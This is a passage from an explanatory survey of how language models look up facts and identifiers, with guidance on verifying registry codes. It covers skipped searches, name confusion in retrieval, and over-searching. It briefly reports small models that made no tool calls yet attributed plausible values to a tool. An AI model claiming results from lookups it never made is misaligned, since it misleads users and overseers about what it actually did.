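Models also searched more often when a news question contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched 98% to 99% of the time with a cue and 77% to 82% of the time without one, while Mistral Small's rate fell from 34% to 2%. A request for a gene's registry number has no such cue, so models may be more likely to answer it from memory.

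The comparison between models is less reliable because GPT-5 mini never received the instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts it did not know. The researchers meant to give every model this instruction. All of these models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Whether a search is necessary depends on the model as well as the question. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models each question ten times without tools. They counted a search as necessary if the model got any of the ten answers wrong. They then gave the models a search tool and asked again. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, the models skipped 57% to 74% of the necessary searches. They also searched on 17% to 34% of the questions they could answer reliably without help.

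The criterion is strict, since a model that was right nine times out of ten still counted as needing to search. But a simple classifier could often determine from the models' internal activity whether a search was necessary, which suggests that the models had some information about the need. Cheng and colleagues traced most of the mismatches to cases where the model did not act on this information.

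*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found a similar signal in six models. A classifier that read the models' activity before they began to answer scored 0.89 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using this signal to steer the models cut their tool calls by 38% and their accuracy by 1.7%. This mainly shows that the signal can prevent unnecessary calls, not that it can get models to make necessary calls they would otherwise skip.

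Models also often skip lookups when they carry out tasks under written rules. In *MANTRA* (2026), failing to make a required tool call accounted for 58% of failed checks across six models. The models tended to make a change before running the lookup that the manual required first.

An answer can appear to come from a lookup that never happened. *ToolFailBench* (2026) describes two small models that completed no tool calls on tasks that required them. In several cases, they still attributed plausible values to the tool. For one model, the missing calls may have been partly due to the software that reads tool calls. A log of the calls is therefore better evidence of a lookup than a mention of the registry in the answer.

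### What can go wrong during a lookup

A search can return the wrong record because two things have nearly the same name. Many search engines convert text into embeddings and look for passages with similar meanings, which makes it hard to tell Pope John X from Pope John XIX. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, measured how often the top ten passages contained the answer:

| Search method | Rare subjects | Popular subjects |
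|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| NV-Embed, a standard embedding method | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| Embeddings with extra training on rare names | 74.5% | 81.3% |

The five genes in the SMIM10 family have similar symbols, which could cause the same confusion. A registry search should therefore match exact words as well as meanings.

Even when the list contains the right record, the model may choose another. "Chest pain", for example, has separate codes for pain related to the heart, the muscles and the breathing, and another for unspecified pain. De Almeida and colleagues analyzed wrong codes and found that the list had contained a right code in 49% of cases. In 35%, the expression was too vague for any code, but the model gave one anyway. In the remaining 16%, the search engine had missed the right code. Some apparent errors came from mistakes in the official list of terms or in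 the answer key.

Search can also make models less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, asked nine models answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The computation used per correct response doubled.

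Models abstained more often when the retrieved text showed that the question had no answer. A registry that reports "no matching gene" may therefore be safer than a search engine that always returns the nearest match.

A failed search doesn't prove that a record is missing, because the search tool may not have access to it. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. The researchers already had a list of 102 such articles. The best tool found 42, and the same tool found 82 when it had a university library login.

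Copying the code is usually the easiest step, although one wrong token still makes a long code incorrect. Very small models can also fail to follow the required format. In the primary-care test, Llama 3.2 1B followed the format in only 1.5% of its responses.

A model can also accurately copy an error from its source. If a web search returned the GPTKB entry that lists ULK1's number under TP53, the model could repeat the mistake. The false references that İlter found in published papers could spread in the same way.

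Sometimes the model's memory is right and the source is wrong. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case where the model remembered the correct identifier, but a search returned a wrong one and the system used that in its calculation. A search that finds nothing could also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. An official registry should normally outweigh a model's memory of a code, but a disagreement with an ordinary web page is a reason to check a second source.

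### Models with a separate store of facts

Most lookup systems add a search tool to an ordinary model, but researchers have also tried moving rare facts out of a model's main parameters. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) extracted 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia, put them in a database, and inserted a database request before each fact in the training text. The model was trained to predict the request but not the fact, so it learned to request facts such as Napoleon's birth date instead of memorizing them.

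A model with 382 million parameters wrote biographies that scored 31.9 out of 100 for factual accuracy, compared with 14.0 for the same model trained in the ordinary way. Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large, scored 34.0. But the database accepts approximate matches, so near-identical names could still cause errors. *KARLA* (2026) adapts the idea for users who want a model to take its facts from a large database they already have.

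Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, kept facts in parameters but divided many of those parameters into blocks by topic. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 groups, then split each group into 16 smaller ones, and so on for four levels, ending with 65,536 groups. Groups at each level can have their own memory block. For each question, the system finds the closest group at each level and adds their blocks to a small main model. A block changes only during training on documents from its group, so unrelated text can't overwrite it.

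One test asked for the atomic numbers of chemical elements, which nobody can work out from the names alone. On the fifth of elements that appeared least often in the training text, a 1.4-billion-parameter model was right 17% of the time, rising to 83% when memory blocks added about 10% more parameters. This is encouraging for arbitrary identifiers, although there are only 118 elements and their numbers appear in many tables. On broader tests of specific knowledge, the blocks raised a 160-million-parameter model's average score from 34.1% to 40.3%. These models still recall facts from their parameters, so users have no record to check an answer against.

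Engram, a design from Peking University and DeepSeek, uses the last few tokens to look up an entry in a large table of learned values. The model reduces the influence of an entry that doesn't fit the context. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared a 27-billion-parameter Engram model with an ordinary model of the same size and computing budget. Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning problems.

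The researchers think reasoning improved because the early layers no longer had to reconstruct familiar names and phrases, so the results provide little evidence about rare codes. But this kind of storage need not slow a model much. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in a computer's ordinary memory, instead of on its graphics processor, slowed the model by less than 3%.

### How to look up an identifier

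For an arbitrary identifier, the safest procedure is usually to search by meaning, copy the code and check what it refers to:

1. Search an official registry using the thing's name and a description, and include older names. A search for MTOR may need its former symbol, FRAP1.
2. Don't start from a remembered number, which may lead to a real record for something else.
3. Compare the full names in the candidate records, and allow "none of these" as an answer.
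4. Let the model choose the record, but have ordinary software copy the code from it.
5. Enter the code in the registry and confirm that it leads to the intended thing. If it doesn't, leave the field blank.

The last step needs to check that the code matches the intended concept as well as that it exists. Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, asked models to supply codes used in drug studies without looking them up. The errors included 18 valid codes for unrelated concepts and only five codes that were malformed or did not exist. They recommend using curated dictionaries and rule-based checks instead of relying on the model's text alone.

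In the made-up gene example, suppose the final check catches three quarters of the wrong numbers, never rejects a right one and takes another 0.01 points off the score. The chance of giving a wrong number falls from 4% to 1%. With a penalty of 30 points, the expected score for looking the number up rises from −0.32 to 0.57, so a lookup with this check is better than abstaining.
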